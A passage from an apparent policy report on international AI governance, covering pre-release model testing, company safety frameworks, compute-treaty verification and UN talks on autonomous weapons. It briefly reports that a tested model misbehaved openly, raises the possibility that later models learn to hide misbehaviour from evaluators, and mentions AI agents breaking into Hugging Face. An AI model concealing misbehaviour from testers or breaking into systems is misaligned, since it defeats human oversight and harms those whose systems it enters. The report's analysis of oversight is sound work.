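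METR was also somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice and report it. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to hide its misbehaviour. Testers cannot rule this out by examining a model just before release. They would need access to the developer's internal systems, so a treaty that required only pre-release tests would not settle whether a model was hiding misbehaviour.

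### Voluntary promises and government institutes

METR could test GPT-5.6 Sol only because OpenAI agreed. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result. But it also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, and that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

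The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) concludes that, without rigorous independent assessment of the kind used for medicines and aircraft, "assurance of safety largely depends on developer goodwill". Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. Companies also set their own risk thresholds, without outside verification. The Panel published these findings on 1 July, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

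Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* objects that the Panel's claims about AI's abilities rely heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. The criticism is fair, but it also supports the Panel's finding, because the Panel has no right to examine models and has to use what others publish.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit in February 2025. In these frameworks, they would set their own thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. These commitments were not legally binding, and there was no penalty for breaking them.

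Most of the leading American developers published frameworks, although xAI had only a draft by the deadline. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for AI safety, compared eight companies and listed frameworks for five American ones but none for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). The promise to stop has also weakened. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

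The EU has gone further, because its code rests on law. The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington. Companies can meet these duties by following the code or in another way. Meta refused to sign the code, but the duties still apply to its models in Europe. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

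CSET judges that the code goes far beyond current industry practice. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* especially praises the requirement to define risk levels in advance, which leaves a company less discretion when it is about to launch a product. But each company still chooses its own levels, so two developers can both comply even if one sets its cyberattack threshold at an attack on a small office network and the other at an attack on a national grid.

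Governments have also begun to test models themselves. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in 2023, and in November 2024 nine countries and the EU launched an international network of such bodies. Members include Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. In a pilot exercise, members tested Llama 3.1 together, partly to learn how differences in method affect the scores. In December 2025 the network replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science", a narrower description of its work. It has no power to demand access to a model or stop a release. The United Nations Panel considers the network one of several partial and ad hoc forums, and suggests a permanent UN platform as one way to bring developers, governments and scientists together.

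### The case for common standards

Common test methods would make results comparable. If one laboratory counted cheating as failure and another counted it as success, they could publish time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol that differed by a factor of more than 20, and a government that had tested neither the model nor the method would not know which to believe. With an agreed method, an institute in Singapore could repeat a test done in London to check the result.

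A shared rule would also remove the advantage companies gain by skipping tests. A developer that spends 20 working days on tests may release its model about a month after a rival that skips them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revised policies make precautions depend on what competitors do, so a promise by one company is unlikely to hold for long. A treaty would impose the same delay on every company in the countries that joined. Those countries could also bar untested models made elsewhere from their markets. The EU's duties already apply to any provider that sells in the EU, wherever it is based.

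Britain wants to pursue such standards through the G20, the group of large economies, which it will chair in 2027. In September Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the General Assembly that he would seek "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, The Journal (2026) reported. Hours earlier, Trump had told the assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in the technology. The G20 includes the United States and China, but it decides by consensus and its declarations are not binding.

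### Objections

The most serious objection to a legal testing duty is that the science is too immature. Britain's AI institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe, and METR's result supports this. A test can still justify a closer look before release, for example if a model takes over a simulated grid, though a model that fails to do so may still be dangerous. A treaty could require testing and publication of the methods now, and leave automatic prohibitions until the results are more reliable. It would also need a rule for unclear results, perhaps that the stricter duties apply until a better test has been done, which would give the company a reason to help develop that test.

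New models can also make a standard outdated within months. According to the United Nations Panel, the best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. Once every leading model scores close to 100 per cent, a test no longer shows which is more capable. Public tests are also less reliable because models may have been trained on the answers. The treaty text should therefore contain the duty to test but leave the tests to a technical committee, which would keep them up to date and some of the questions secret.

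Cost is a different problem, because most countries have no frontier developer to regulate but would still depend on the test results. The Panel reports that even in rich countries, most governments lack the technical staff to keep up with AI, and that most UN members rely on systems they cannot inspect or audit. These countries could accept test results from the developer's home country, as aviation authorities often do with new aircraft. The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of this, because American regulators had left much of the safety assessment to Boeing and other countries had largely relied on the American certificate.

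Tests done only in rich countries can also miss local dangers. Models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data. The Panel gives the example of a fraud in East Africa that uses mobile payments and a local language. An English-language test in San Francisco would probably not detect it. Regional institutes could share the cost of local tests and contribute their results to the common standard. Frontier developers could pay for the tests through a fee, since their products create the need for them.

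## Verification and a possible international institution

A government that makes its companies test their models and hold back the dangerous ones loses time to any rival that only pretends to do the same. Before accepting such a duty, it would want a way to verify that others are keeping the agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into confirming that a state used its declared computers as it says and making sure that it has no undeclared ones. The paper, which the research organisation RAND released before formal peer review, covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

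### What inspectors could observe

Large computing sites are the easiest to find. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, measure a site's size in H100s, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. They consider a site with 100,000 of these chips hard to hide because of its size and electricity use, and think intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, so they have a reason to be optimistic about enforcing a ban. Satellite and infrared images can locate a data centre but do not show what its machines are computing, and a government may refuse to let inspectors into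 a military site.

Inspectors could track new chips from the factory. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, points out in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a few plants make virtually all high-end AI chips, using memory and machinery from a handful of suppliers. An agency could record each chip's serial number at the plant and later check that the chip is in a declared data centre. Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace, especially smuggled ones, which leave no proper sales records. Barnett warns that a small share of the world's chips could still be enough for a large secret training run.

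Inside a data centre, inspectors would have to distinguish the training of a new model from the everyday use of an old one, because both run on the same chips. Baker and colleagues describe three technical methods. Security features in the chips could log what they run, devices on the cables could record the data passing between chips, and sensors could measure electricity use. Inspectors could also repeat part of the declared training on their own machines and compare the results. Suppose a company declares 60 days of training on 10,000 chips, but inspectors estimate from the repeated part that 40 days would have been enough. They would then ask what the chips did for the other 20 days.

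These methods are not ready, because engineers have yet to build many of the devices or test them against a determined cheat. A state may also distrust chips that a rival's companies designed. Whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence work are available now, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how well those people keep quiet. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, states could switch off their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, but they would also lose all legitimate use of the chips.

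Inspectors could check a company's test results by rerunning the tests, but they would first need to know that they had the right model. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's weights, would help because changing even one weight changes the code. The company could still give the tested model new tools or instructions after the inspection, or use a second model that it never declared. Even if inspectors confirm a score, the test may not measure the right danger.

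### Why software in a weapon is harder to check

A nuclear test shakes the ground and can release radioactive gas. When North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006, other countries detected the test without needing to send inspectors there. The explosion was small, but earthquake sensors in many countries registered it at once, and two weeks later a monitoring station in northern Canada detected radioactive xenon from it.

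Software in a weapon leaves no comparable trace. A drone might have one setting in which an operator must approve every target and another in which it selects and attacks targets by itself. The drone and the crater it leaves would look the same from a satellite in either case. Its makers can test the second setting in a computer simulation, indoors and without an explosion.

An inspector who was allowed to open the drone could read the setting on that day, but the armed forces could change it after the inspector left and send the change to thousands of drones within hours. The lack of a radio link would be suspicious, because nobody could approve the drone's targets in flight, but a drone that has a link may still attack without waiting for approval. A drone's internal records could show whether an operator approved a particular strike, but the state under suspicion holds those records and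 could edit them.

Few armed forces would show a rival a weapon's software, because the rival could learn from it how to jam or deceive the weapon. Monitoring chips would also help little, since a drone can recognise targets with a single small chip and a model that took little computation to train. An agreement on human control of weapons would therefore have to rely on different, and probably weaker, evidence than an agreement on frontier models.

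### Three bodies that could serve as models

The IAEA, which Støre and Balakrishnan both named as a model, is the only one of the three usual examples with inspectors. It monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, according to Scher and colleagues. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material. Inspectors then measure it, seal containers and install cameras. If the figures do not match, the agency's board of 35 governments can report the state to the UN Security Council, but the agency cannot impose sanctions itself.

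The comparison with AI fails because the agency has limited authority to inspect the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises. They decide for themselves which civilian sites to open, and inspectors do not count their warheads. An AI agency would have to begin with the two leading powers, the United States and China. It would also have to monitor model weights, which, unlike uranium, are easy to copy. Barnett puts the weights of the top openly available models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

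Balakrishnan's other model, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), sets technical standards and coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits. Its frequency rules bind member states. Most of its technical standards are voluntary, but companies follow them because a telephone that doesn't meet them may not connect to the network. AI safety standards lack this advantage, because an untested model works with other software just as well as a tested one.

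Like the ITU, the ISO and the IEC could write such standards, and they already have a joint committee on AI. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Kristina Fort, who thinks government AI institutes could work faster, although other states might consider their standards less legitimate.

The third example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Scientists assess published research for it, and governments approve the summary line by line. This is slow, but governments then find it awkward to reject the findings later. The UN's Scientific Panel on AI has a similar task but no right to examine models.

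| Body | Main function | Where AI proposals borrow it | What they omit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Inspection | Finland-Norway call and Singapore, as a possible task for a new institution | A legal right to enter sites; reports to the Security Council |
| ITU | Standards | Singapore, as a possible later institution | Binding rules like those on radio frequencies |
| IPCC | Assessment of research | The UN's Scientific Panel, already at work | Line-by-line approval by governments |

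Governments have so far created only the body that needs the least power. Scholefield and colleagues describe an intermediate option that researchers have proposed, in which an international organisation would certify that a country's regulator meets common standards. National officials would inspect the companies. Certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries, so a country that stayed out would lose customers.

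### Three draft treaties

The three detailed proposals all come from outside government, and they differ mainly in how much they leave to national authorities.

In the conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues proposed in 2025, government AI institutes would oversee audits and set a computation threshold. They would test models above the threshold at intervals during training, with access to the models' inner workings. Private auditors would check the developer's security and safety management. Companies that rent out computing power would have to identify their customers and report how much they use. If the institutes called for a pause, the developer's government would have to enforce it. Scholefield and colleagues think inspections by an international body might cause less suspicion between states, but they do not require such a body. Their outline contains no penalty for a government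 that lets a company ignore a pause.

Miotti (2023) proposed an early version of a fixed limit on training compute in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. States would regulate models trained with more than 10²¹ operations and ban those above 10²⁴, as well as any AI at or above human level. They would declare their large stocks of chips and practise stopping a training run before or just after it crossed the limit. But they would only have to negotiate in good faith about outside investigators and an agency. They would report suspected violations to the Security Council, where a permanent member could veto any action against itself. The ban also covers possessing and using models above the limit, so everyone who has downloaded Llama 3.1 would have to delete it.

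The strictest text is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The draft bans training above 10²⁴ operations, but lets people keep using existing models and train them further with up to 10²³ operations. Developers would report any run above 10²² operations to a new agency beforehand, and could start if the agency had not replied within 30 days. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, states would have to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and move it to a declared site.

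| | Conditional treaty | Computing-cap treaty | If Anyone Builds It draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight begins at | A level that AI institutes set | 10²¹ operations | 10²² operations |
| Ban begins at | No fixed level | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁴ operations; 10²³ for further training of an existing model |
| Trigger for action | An institute finds an unacceptable risk | A model exceeds the cap, or a state suspects dangerous development | Excessive training, undeclared chips or banned research |
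| Inspectors | AI institutes and private auditors, perhaps an international body | Still to be negotiated | A new agency |
| Enforcement | The government makes the company pause | National law; reports to the Security Council | Sanctions, then sabotage, seizure or military attack |

The If Anyone Builds It draft would let the agency inspect a suspected site at 24 hours' notice if a majority of its 15-member council agreed. The five permanent members of the Security Council would have seats but no veto. A closely related draft by Scher and colleagues instead gives the United States and China a council of their own that decides by consensus. This fits the distribution of power better, but it also appears to let either government block the council from approving an inspection on its territory, although both could still gather intelligence by themselves.

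The most dangerous clause in the draft would allow a party, as a last resort, to destroy another state's AI hardware, even if that state had never joined the treaty. The other parties would promise not to retaliate, but a state outside the treaty would not be bound by that promise and might have nuclear weapons. The drafters base the clause on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but many international lawyers would reject an attack on a data centre that posed no imminent threat. The drafters describe the text as an illustration, concede that they are not well versed in international law, and call most of their numbers guesses.

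### How long a small cluster would need

The draft's numbers show how long someone with the largest permitted undeclared cluster would need to reach the training cap. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- The cap is 10²⁴ operations.
- The cluster has 16 H100s, the most that the draft leaves unmonitored.
- Each chip can perform 990 trillion operations a second, the draft's figure for calculations with 16-bit numbers.
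- The chips achieve 50 per cent of that speed. The draft gives no figure for this, but Scher and colleagues use 50 per cent and call it realistic but optimistic.
- The cluster runs without a break and has no link to any other.

Dividing the cap by the cluster's actual speed gives the time:

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5) ≈ 1.26 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years.

The chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. The draft counts each 8-bit operation in full, so the cluster would reach the cap in two years, the figure Scher and colleagues give. The same method gives the time to reach other levels.

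| Level | Operations | Time with 16-bit numbers | Time with 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | 10²² | 15 days | 7 days |
| Cap on further training of an existing model | 10²³ | 146 days | 73 days |
| Cap on new models | 10²⁴ | 4 years | 2 years |
| Llama 3.1 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 152 years | 76 years |

The limit of 16 chips protects the cap on new models fairly well, but the cap on further training much less. Someone could download a powerful model and exceed the further-training cap within five months, using equipment that cost about $500,000 in 2025. Larger hidden sites are a greater danger. With 1,000 H100s, the number at which Scher and colleagues begin to doubt that the site would be found, a developer would reach the cap on new models in 23 days. With 10,000, it would take just over two days.

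### Ways around the inspectors

A developer could also divide the work among many small clusters. A hundred clusters of 16 chips, each in a different building, would together perform 10²⁴ operations in about 15 days if they lost no time exchanging data. The chips would cost about $50 million at 2025 prices. The If Anyone Builds It draft treats clusters that work together as one, so this would be illegal under it, but inspectors would have to discover that the clusters were working together.

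Slow links between buildings used to make training across them impractical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research in which large-scale training needed only about a hundredth of the usual data capacity between chips. It concludes that within a decade governments could lose the ability to physically detect frontier training. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the 16-chip limit, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Each would put more ordinary users under surveillance, and a capable state might disguise the traffic anyway.

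Like the EU's threshold, the cap would weaken as training methods improved, even if everybody obeyed it. Barnett reports estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lowest rate, work that now takes 16 chips four years would take them 16 months after one year of improvement and less than two months after three. At the highest rate, it would take 24 days after one year. By then the run would also use far less computation than the cap allows, so the agency would have to keep lowering the cap. The draft allows the agency's head to lower it immediately for 30 days, after which the council must agree.

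Both MIRI drafts therefore ban research that makes training more efficient. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for inspectors to interview them and track where they work. This supervision would heavily burden people who had done nothing wrong, and an authoritarian government could easily abuse it. It would also fail if AI systems could do the research themselves.

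Inspections could expose secrets. A foreign inspector could steal a company's model weights or learn what an army runs in its data centres. Scher and colleagues would let inspectors read code and data on site but not take any storage device away. This protects files better than ideas, since an inspector can remember a training method. Devices that report only whether a rule was broken would protect more secrets, if both sides could be persuaded that nobody had tampered with them.

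A state can also refuse entry. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two North Korean sites where it suspected undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and a month later announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency reported the case to the Security Council, but North Korea went on to build nuclear weapons. An AI treaty could make refusal itself a violation, as Baker and colleagues suggest, so that inspectors would not have to prove what a site contained. Other states would still have to decide how to respond. If the United States or China refused entry, the other states' most credible response would be to stop observing the treaty's limits themselves.

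Verification would become much harder once a dangerous model existed. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 chips or more, but running it takes only a few. A government that deleted its copy could not prove that it had not kept another. Barnett concludes that governments should set up monitoring before such a model appears. He would let existing models keep running because he does not consider them catastrophically dangerous. Some governments may disagree with that assessment after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

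Negotiators could start with what they can already detect. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground, where tests were difficult to distinguish from earthquakes. Scher and colleagues outline a similar sequence for AI, in which states would first declare sites with more than 100,000 H100 chips, then those with more than 10,000 some weeks later. Registering these sites would require no new technology, and each government could check the other's list against its own satellite images. But a secret site with 1,000 chips could go undetected for years.

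## What human control of autonomous weapons would require

Inspectors could learn little from a weapon's software, so an agreement on autonomous weapons would mostly have to regulate what commanders may use them to attack, over how large an area and for how long. Governments in the CCW's expert group spent three years turning the idea of human control into rules of this kind. They agreed on a non-binding text in September 2026, and two months later the CCW's parties extended the talks to 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*.

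### Selecting and engaging a target

The expert group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon identifies a target when, for example, its software matches a camera image to the shape of a rocket launcher. It selects the target when it picks that launcher to attack, and engages the target when it fires at it or dives into it.

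Under the draft, a heat-seeking missile is not normally an autonomous weapon, because the pilot has chosen the aircraft it follows. A drone sent to search a valley and attack any rocket launcher there is autonomous, even though an officer chose the type of target. The draft also covers weapons that only damage objects or injure people, although the official term is "lethal" autonomous weapon systems.

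Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, explained on 4 September 2026 how governments understood the final definition, according to a United Nations machine transcript. The definition depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended. It makes an exception for a "specific group of targets", meaning targets that the people planning the attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. The exception does not apply if they choose only a category, such as tanks, and the system determines which tanks to attack.

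The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, last revised in 2023, makes a similar distinction. It calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Sari (2026) notes in *Target Selection by AWS* that the directive defines an operator as a person, so a human always makes this choice. The exception could still be wide, because a specific group might be an armoured brigade, which can have hundreds of vehicles spread over a large area, some of them parked next to houses.

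### Prohibiting some weapons and regulating the rest

The draft follows what diplomats call the two-tier approach. Governments would ban autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully and set conditions for using the others. Whether a use is lawful depends mainly on three rules in the laws of war. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians. They must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also take feasible precautions, including calling off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

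The December draft repeats existing law by banning the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with the laws of war. It also bans the use of any autonomous weapon whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. This second ban is more useful in practice. Whether a weapon passes the test can depend on where it is used, so one that passes in a desert may fail in a town.

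The conditions for all other weapons are weaker. According to the draft, "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed", and states "should" ensure it through a list of measures. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objects that the draft does not clearly prohibit systems that inherently lack such control. A state that fielded such a system could argue that it had only ignored a recommendation.

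The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war and assists their victims, supports the two-tier approach but wants stricter rules. In August 2026, ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the latest draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty and proposed two additions:

- a ban on autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people
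- a rule that commanders may use other autonomous weapons only against things that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships

The second proposal would exclude objects that, unlike tanks, are military targets only temporarily. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that an army borrows to carry soldiers. An autonomous weapon sent to attack the bus might reach it after the soldiers have left and the usual passengers have returned.

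### One weapon used twice

The regulated tier relies on limits that commanders set before they launch a weapon. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023) records the expert group's agreement that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations. The December draft adds a limit on the number of attacks. People must also be able to deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" it must be able to destroy or disable itself, so a weapon that nobody can deactivate would meet the condition if it eventually shut itself down.

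Suppose an army has a loitering weapon, a small drone that carries an explosive charge and circles over an area until it finds a target. Its software searches for mobile rocket launchers, and when it identifies one, the drone dives into it without human approval. An operator can call the drone off by radio, and the charge disables itself when the permitted time runs out. A commander uses this weapon once in the morning and once in the afternoon.

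| Limit | Morning | Afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Rocket launchers, which scouts have just seen there | Rocket launchers, which may or may not be there |
| Area | 1 square kilometre of open military ground | 400 square kilometres, including towns |
| Duration | 10 minutes | 6 hours |
| Number of attacks | One | One |
| Predictability | The commander knows what the drone will fly over | The commander can only guess |
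| Ability to intervene | Radio contact throughout | Hills block the radio for part of the flight |

Multiplying area by time gives a rough measure of how much the drone may encounter. The result is 14,400 times as large for the afternoon flight as for the morning flight. Suppose the software mistakes one civilian vehicle in 10,000 for a rocket launcher. If two civilian vehicles stray onto the military ground in the morning, the chance of a mistake is about 0.02 per cent. If the drone examines 5,000 civilian vehicles in the afternoon and encounters no real launcher, the chance that it mistakes at least one of them is about 39 per cent, assuming independent errors. The software is equally accurate on both flights, so a laboratory test of its accuracy cannot show whether a particular use is lawful.

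Even a correct identification may not justify a strike. If the drone finds a real launcher beside a hospital, somebody has to weigh the military advantage of destroying it against the likely deaths. In the morning, the commander can make that judgement before launch, and it will probably still hold ten minutes later. That isn't possible in the afternoon, because nobody knows before launch where the launcher will be.

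To meet the limits, the commander could exclude the towns from the afternoon mission, use a second drone to relay the radio signal, or send the weapon only after scouts had found a launcher. He could also have an operator approve each attack, although the weapon would then not be acting autonomously. The limit on the number of attacks makes no difference to one drone with one charge, but it would matter if he launched fifty, because they would run the same software and could all make the same mistake.

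The draft contains no figures for area or duration. The CCW's parties have agreed on figures before for mines, which are much simpler weapons but also attack without further human action. The 1996 version of their protocol on mines requires at least 90 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. A single time limit for autonomous weapons would hardly suit every setting, because six hours over the open ocean may endanger fewer civilians than ten minutes over a market. Negotiators could set different limits for towns, open land and the sea.

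### Three wordings

Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in 2013, and many campaigners still prefer it. They generally mean that a person must understand the weapon and its surroundings well enough to foresee what it will attack, and must be able to intervene in time. This reading would allow the morning flight but not the afternoon one. But the term has no agreed definition, and a strict reader could demand that a person approve every attack, which would rule out the morning flight too.

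The December draft's wording, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", lets the required control vary with the situation. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair asked delegations whether a person could exercise this control indirectly, before the system selects a target. Italy later described the control in the final text as direct or indirect. The morning flight is therefore acceptable, because the commander's choice of place and time is a form of control. The afternoon flight would probably fail the separate requirement that its effects be foreseeable and limited, but a government could argue that instructions at launch were a form of control appropriate to the context.

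By September 2026 delegates were speaking of "control and human judgement". In the new word order, "human" modifies only "judgement", so a government could argue that software may exercise the control. Human Rights Watch and France both read the text as requiring human control.

The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and does not mention human control in this requirement. American diplomats have told the CCW that no single level suits every case and that judgement does not have to mean manual control. The directive also requires realistic testing, and the weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials. The directive could permit the afternoon flight if the weapon had passed these reviews and the commander judged the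 risk to civilians lawful. Trump ordered an update to the directive in June 2026, but it had not appeared by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*.

The choice between "judgement" and "control" matters most after launch. A commander can exercise judgement once and then have no further involvement, whereas control suggests that somebody can still affect what the weapon does, or has confined it so tightly that nobody needs to.

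### A ship's automatic missile defence

Many warships have guns that shoot down incoming missiles automatically. The American Phalanx, in service since 1980, can detect, track and fire at a missile by itself once the crew has switched it to automatic. It fits the CCW's definition of an autonomous weapon. If a person had to approve each shot, the gun might fire too late to save the ship. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and appears 15 kilometres away arrives in 50 seconds. At three times that speed it arrives in about 17 seconds, and an enemy may fire several at once.

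Such a gun can still be under human control if control means limits and supervision. Its targets are missiles, which are military by nature and carry no people. It covers only the few kilometres around the ship, and the crew can watch it and switch it off. It is harder to limit how long the gun operates and how many shots it fires, because a ship may need protection for weeks against an unknown number of missiles. The crew would have to adjust the gun to its surroundings and supervise it more closely in a strait under a civilian air route than in mid-ocean. The gun can also endanger friendly forces. In the 1991 Gulf War, an American frigate's Phalanx fired at decoy material from the battleship USS Missouri, and a few rounds hit the battleship.

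Human approval does not guarantee human control. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile system in Kuwait wrongly classified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The crew had about a minute to decide. They accepted the classification and shot the jet down, killing both airmen. Their decision would have met the requirements of a treaty that only required a person to approve the shot. For real control, the person also needs time, independent information and a realistic chance to disagree.

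The next table shows how each set of rules would probably apply to the three cases.

| Rules | Morning flight | Afternoon flight | Ship's missile defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Allowed, unless a person must approve every attack | Prohibited | Allowed under supervision, with the same exception |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Allowed | Probably prohibited, but governments could dispute the context | Allowed |
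| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Allowed | Possible after reviews, if the commander judges it lawful | Allowed; supervised defences of this kind need no senior review |
| ICRC proposals | Allowed, because the drone targets launchers and not people | Prohibited, because nobody can foresee the effects | Allowed against missiles |

### What governments removed from the draft

In den Bosch summarised the final text for the CCW's parties a week after its adoption, according to a machine transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The text contains the definition, prohibitions and other rules drawn from the laws of war, and the requirement of control and human judgement. It also includes measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life and provisions on responsibility. He called the result monumental. Austria told the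 same meeting that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute.

The Washington Post reported on 26 September that the United States and Russia had made these changes in a closed session of about 15 hours with the cameras off. It relied on documents and three unnamed sources, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). Public statements by named governments and organisations, and a comparison of the drafts, confirm much but not all of this account.

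| Provision | December 2025 draft | When it disappeared | Who removed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only against military objects | Included | By July 2026 | Unknown |
| No making, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | Included | 3 September | The chair, because delegations disagreed about the wording |
| Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable systems | Absent, but back by July | Last two days | The US and Russia, according to Human Rights Watch and, for the first two terms, the Post |
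| Due regard for ethical considerations | Included | September session | The US and Russia, according to both |
| Rules apply to design and development | Included | September session | States including the US and Russia, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Human control serves all international law | Included | September session | States including the US and Russia, according to Human Rights Watch |
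| Legal review of modified weapons | Included | September session | Unknown; the US said the group needed more time |
| Human check of AI-selected targets before a strike | No such rule | September session, according to the Post | The US and Russia, according to the Post |

An early draft required predictability, but the chair had dropped the requirement by December 2025, and Human Rights Watch complained about this in January. A paragraph in the July draft restored it. On 3 September the chair said that some delegations did not accept the terms in that paragraph as agreed legal language, but he kept them and added an explanation, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text omits them.

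The chair deleted the paragraph on manufacture, stockpiling and transfer. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and he thought "should" would weaken existing duties. Austria, Brazil and Belgium said they regretted the deletion. He also replaced a requirement that people understand a weapon's effects with a requirement only that states ensure the effects can be understood.

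The ethics clause is the best documented of the late deletions. It was in the December draft, Human Rights Watch lists it as cut, and Panama, which took part in the talks, publicly regretted its absence. Panama also regretted the lack of practical guidance on how to exercise human control.

The Post's claim about human checks is the least certain. The December draft required a human to assess legal obligations, particularly the effects of the weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions, but not to verify each target. The ICRC's comments on the July draft do not mention a duty to verify each target either, and such a duty would be odd in a text about weapons that by definition choose targets without human intervention. The Post's sources may have meant the broader legal assessment.

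The United States and Russia probably led the changes. On the last day, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that diplomats were already worried about opposition from both countries. Human Rights Watch blames them by name, but observers had to leave the final negotiations, so it is better placed to compare the texts than to say who demanded what. The head of the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots also accused their allies, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*. On 3 September, the American delegate had asked only for the law to be stated accurately, calling this a technical exercise, and Russia had wanted "fine-tuning". The State Department and the Russian foreign ministry did not answer the Post. No public record shows which of the two countries asked for a particular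 deletion.

Removing the word "ethical" will probably change less on the battlefield than removing "predictable" and "reliable", because nobody had defined "due regard" for ethics, whereas engineers can measure how consistently a weapon performs. A commander who understands that the drone might hit a civilian lorry in the afternoon can satisfy a rule that its effects be understandable, but a reliability requirement would oblige the army to show that such mistakes were rare. Removing design and development from the text also makes it easier for a state to build a weapon first and consider its lawful uses afterwards.

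### Arguments for new rules

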